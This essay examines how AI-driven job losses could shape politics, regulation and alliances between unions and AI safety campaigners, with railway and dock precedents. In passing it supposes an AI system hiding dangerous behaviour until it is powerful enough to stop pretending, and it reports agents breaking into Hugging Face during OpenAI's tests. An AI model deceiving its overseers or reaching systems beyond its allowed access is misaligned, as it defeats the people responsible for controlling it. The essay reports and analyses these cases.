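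Worried people may still do very little. In a survey by Battiston and colleagues, about 43 per cent of people said they would sign a petition on AI, but only about 3 per cent did. Of those who signed, 52 per cent chose a petition asking governments both to promote AI and to protect workers, 36 per cent one that focused on protecting workers, and 12 per cent one in favour of AI.

Researchers disagree about which worries make people act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a trial by Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults. The trial scored each type of harm by how willing people were to act after reading about it. Environmental damage scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14. CFG's *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization* reports that risks to jobs and children stood out in an American test with 1,063 people. Both results suggest campaigners will recruit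 more people by talking about jobs than about extinction. But in Britain, a dispute over a local data centre might work better than either.

### Strong politics, weak policy

Leicht explains in *AI & Jobs* why politicians might take up job losses but struggle to do anything useful about them. Voters understand unemployment and usually blame the government for it. They remember what happened to mining and factory towns, but have no experience of losing control of a superintelligent machine. Either party might hope to win votes with the issue.

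Leicht judges a policy by whether a mainstream politician would be happy to introduce it as a bill tomorrow. A basic income fails because many voters dislike it and it does not restore the influence that workers lose. Giving everyone a share of computing power fails because hardly anyone wants one. Governments could steer companies towards AI that assists people, but companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents that work alone. Barriers to using AI would slow replacement only until less restricted competitors took the business. If experts offer nothing better, Leicht expects politicians to recycle familiar ideas such as tariffs, breaking up technology companies, and rules like those against automation at American ports.

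American lawmakers have since written many of the bills Leicht found missing, including ones to tax AI and improve unemployment benefits. Congress has passed none of the main ones. California has passed several laws, but only after removing their most demanding parts. So Leicht was too pessimistic about whether politicians would write bills, but so far he has been mostly right that strong ones are hard to pass.

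Job losses may not lead both parties to favour regulation. In a follow-up essay, Leicht argues that Democrats have more to gain from attacking AI, because young office workers in cities are more exposed to it and more likely to vote Democratic. Republicans could instead celebrate the construction and factory jobs that AI investment creates. They would also find it awkward to campaign against an industry that a Republican president has promoted.

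Attitudes could change quickly if many people lost their jobs at once. In the ChinaTalk interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht suggests that a few concentrated layoffs might be enough, especially among young graduates, because so many voters have children who hope for an office career. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* offers the more specific guess that a backlash would come if unemployment rose by two percentage points and the public clearly blamed AI, but nobody has tested either prediction.

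### Using unrest to win a ban

The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred want safety campaigners to take advantage of such a backlash. They think humanity may need a lasting international ban on frontier AI to survive, and in *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, they look for a way to win one. They start from a proposal by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that campaigners should use AI accidents to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a company can dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, and that a large one may come too late. There may also be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending.

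Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss, and would bring in unions and perhaps small businesses that ignore warnings about extinction. But Sterri and Skjelbred think jobs would have to disappear quickly. If they disappeared slowly, some workers would find new ones, governments would calm others with small concessions, and many would blame themselves for not learning new skills. In the short run, their strategy might mean supporting faster automation and opposing policies that soften it, such as labour protections, AI taxes or a basic income, because "workers need to feel the pain". Campaigners would then turn the workers' anger into a demand for a ban.

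Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this plan is ethically dubious and could backfire. Unemployed experts might help terrorists misuse AI, angry voters might elect an authoritarian government, and unstable countries might go to war. Any of these could make an international ban less likely. The plan might also require some campaigners to speed up automation while others organised its victims, and it would collapse if the public found out.

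Their moral defence is weak. They argue that employers may normally replace workers with machines, partly because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. But a campaigner who opposed unemployment benefits to make a dismissed bookkeeper angrier would be using her suffering as a means to an end. The usual defence of automation does not justify that, and it is stronger when governments help people who lose their jobs.

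The evidence so far also does not fit the plan. Employers are hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations, but total employment has held up. This is the slow kind of change that Sterri and Skjelbred expect to divide workers. An experiment by Anelli and colleagues, which Battiston and colleagues cite, does give Sterri and Skjelbred some support. Workers who watched AI do their most common task changed their views on restricting technology, for example through an automation tax, but not on ordinary redistribution. However, Borwein and colleagues found that moving jobs abroad increases support for candidates who promise to protect workers in a way that automation does not.

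### Would workers support rules built for safety?

Even if workers became angry enough to act, they might not demand the ban that safety campaigners want. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht expects that 10 per cent unemployment would lead to a pause on deploying AI but not necessarily on developing it. Workers would mainly object that AI was suddenly everywhere. A government could satisfy them by keeping AI agents out of offices, while companies continued to build more powerful systems for their own use. Safety campaigners worry about those internal systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in OpenAI's own tests.

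| Measure | For bookkeepers | For data centre builders | For safety campaigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI agents in offices | Jobs protected while the ban holds | Less work if demand for AI falls | Companies can still build dangerous systems |
| Pause on training more powerful AI | Existing agents can still replace them | Possibly less work | More time for safety research |
| Moratorium on new data centres | Replacement may slow down | Jobs lost | Development may slow down |
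| Limits on workplace surveillance and automated dismissal | Better treatment, but an agent can still replace them | Better treatment | Very little effect on dangerous systems |

Unions and AI safety groups do cooperate where their interests overlap. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) is a letter signed by the AFL-CIO, several large unions, and two groups known for their work on AI safety, the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI. The signers ask Congress for basic protections for workers and want states to remain free to go further. Safety groups benefit from that freedom too, because the main American laws on frontier AI come from states. But the signers do not ask for a cap on AI or a ban on superintelligence.

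Safety advocates also sought support from SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, for SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Leicht warns that such alliances can cost safety groups their access to politicians who favour technology. But if the groups avoid alliances altogether, they may find nobody willing to spend political effort on their proposals.

Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence want more AI in workplaces. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* argues for an international ban because nobody knows how to control such systems, but welcomes the British government's efforts to spread AI across the economy. A bookkeeper could reasonably support this ban and still want protection from the AI tools it would allow.

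New evidence could also split the coalition. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to analyse what guests on a popular technology podcast said about AI. On both extinction and jobs, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, though podcast guests are not typical voters. Forecasts can change as evidence arrives. If researchers found a reliable way to control AI, many safety campaigners might drop their demand for a pause, but unions would still have reason to want one.

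### When customers go elsewhere

A limit on replacement creates an opportunity for anyone who can avoid it. Leicht expects many professions to lobby for laws that reserve their work for people, and expects companies run almost entirely by AI to undercut those professions.

Suppose a state requires accountancy offices to use human bookkeepers. Each earns $40,000 a year and prepares 50 sets of accounts, so each set costs $800 in wages. A software company then sells clients an AI agent that costs $200 per set, and insists that it is selling a program, not accountancy. If half the clients switch, half the bookkeepers could lose their jobs even though every office obeys the law. The state could ban that program, but it would also have to stop chatbots from answering accounting questions and deal with free models that people run on their own computers.

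Limits on replacement are easier to enforce where customers need official approval. A tax office could refuse accounts that a licensed person had not reviewed, wherever the client bought the software. Courts can do the same with legal documents, and pharmacies with prescriptions. But this may protect very few jobs if the law accepts a quick review, and it doesn't protect work that never reaches an official.

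Protecting existing jobs can also make it harder for workers to find new ones. Leicht offers Germany as a warning. In his account, strong protection against dismissal made employers reluctant to hire and made it risky for new companies to expand. This suited carmakers while they were gradually improving the same kind of car, but they struggled to change when electric cars arrived, and their workers could lose their jobs anyway if the companies failed. German carmakers also face expensive energy and strong Chinese rivals, so job protection is at most part of the explanation. The German example is still a reason to prefer rules that help people move between jobs. Leicht tentatively favours subsidies for hiring young office workers, so that companies keep training their future senior staff.

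### Work that moves abroad

If a state limits AI, companies may move the work to places without limits. A government can respond by regulating what companies sell in its market as well as what they do on its territory. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. Similarly, a country could require human review of all accounts for its residents, including accounts prepared abroad, so that local and foreign firms would face the same costs.

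Such a rule cannot protect exporters. If a local firm pays $800 for work that costs a foreign rival $200, it will probably lose its foreign clients whatever the law at home requires. Inspectors would also struggle to detect AI used earlier in production. They can test an imported car's brakes, but they cannot tell from the car whether people or machines kept the manufacturer's accounts.

Governments fear falling behind militarily as well as economically. Leicht argues that a treaty to pause frontier AI would hurt the United States more than China, because AI is one of the few fields in which the United States is clearly ahead. China could use the pause to improve its own chip industry and then restart the race in a stronger position. The United States would therefore want limits on Chinese chipmaking too, and those limits would be extremely hard to verify. He considers a modest, coordinated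 slowdown more realistic than an indefinite pause.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that both countries would be safer if neither built a system it could not control, and that both could monitor the large data centres that frontier AI needs. This is a reasonable case for a cap on the most powerful systems, but a much weaker one for rules that protect jobs. A small model on an ordinary computer may be enough to replace a bookkeeper, and foreign inspectors could not find every computer running one.

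A country can limit replacement on its own more easily when the work has to be done locally. A shop in Rhode Island cannot move its checkout to another country, and a hospital patient needs someone at the bedside. Rules that protect cashiers or nurses may therefore last longer than rules that protect bookkeepers or programmers.

### Lessons from the railways

Steam locomotives needed a fireman to tend the boiler. Diesels have no such boiler, but in 1937, when they were still new, the firemen's union won an agreement that kept firemen on most of them. A presidential commission concluded in 1962 that diesel freight trains did not need firemen. The following year, Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national strike, and the arbitrators let the railways eliminate about 90 per cent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard work, though firemen with long service could stay. The union and the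 railways did not settle the dispute until 1972, long after diesels had replaced steam.

The railways claimed that outdated work rules of all kinds cost them about $600 million a year. The unions disputed this and argued that a second person in the cab made trains safer. Rules that outlive their purpose often survive this way, because the people they protect find a new reason for them. The new reason may be good, so regulators have to test it.

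In 2013, a runaway oil train with a one-person crew killed 47 people in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. In 2016, the US Federal Railroad Administration proposed generally requiring two people on a train, but acknowledged that it lacked conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, under President Trump, and adopted a similar rule in 2024, under President Biden. A rule requiring human workers can therefore change with the government when its safety benefits are uncertain.

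### Lessons from the docks

Shipping containers threatened dockworkers' jobs because companies could pack them far from the port. From 1969, a contract rule gave East Coast dockworkers the exclusive right to pack and unpack many containers within 50 miles of a port. Employers and regulators fought over the rule for years. The Supreme Court accepted it under labour law in 1985, but the Federal Maritime Commission then found that it broke shipping law, and a court upheld that decision in 1988. The rule had lasted almost two decades, but it did not stop containers from transforming the industry.

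East Coast dockworkers still have a contract that forbids fully automated equipment. They went on strike for three days in October 2024 and won a new agreement that runs until September 2030. It lets employers introduce some partly automated machines if they guarantee jobs. The dockworkers can win such terms because a strike stops cargo immediately and shipping companies have few other ports to use.

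The ban may cost customers less than one might expect. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation, found in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. In 2024, the US Government Accountability Office reported mixed effects from automation at American ports. Employers may still save on wages, but ships do not necessarily leave sooner. If AI made automated ports much faster, the ban would become more expensive and harder to defend.

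West Coast dockworkers took a different approach in 1960 and let employers introduce new machinery in exchange for about $29 million, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings for registered workers. They could get this much because employers still needed them to load the ships. Bookkeepers who wanted a similar deal would have to negotiate it while their clients still needed them.
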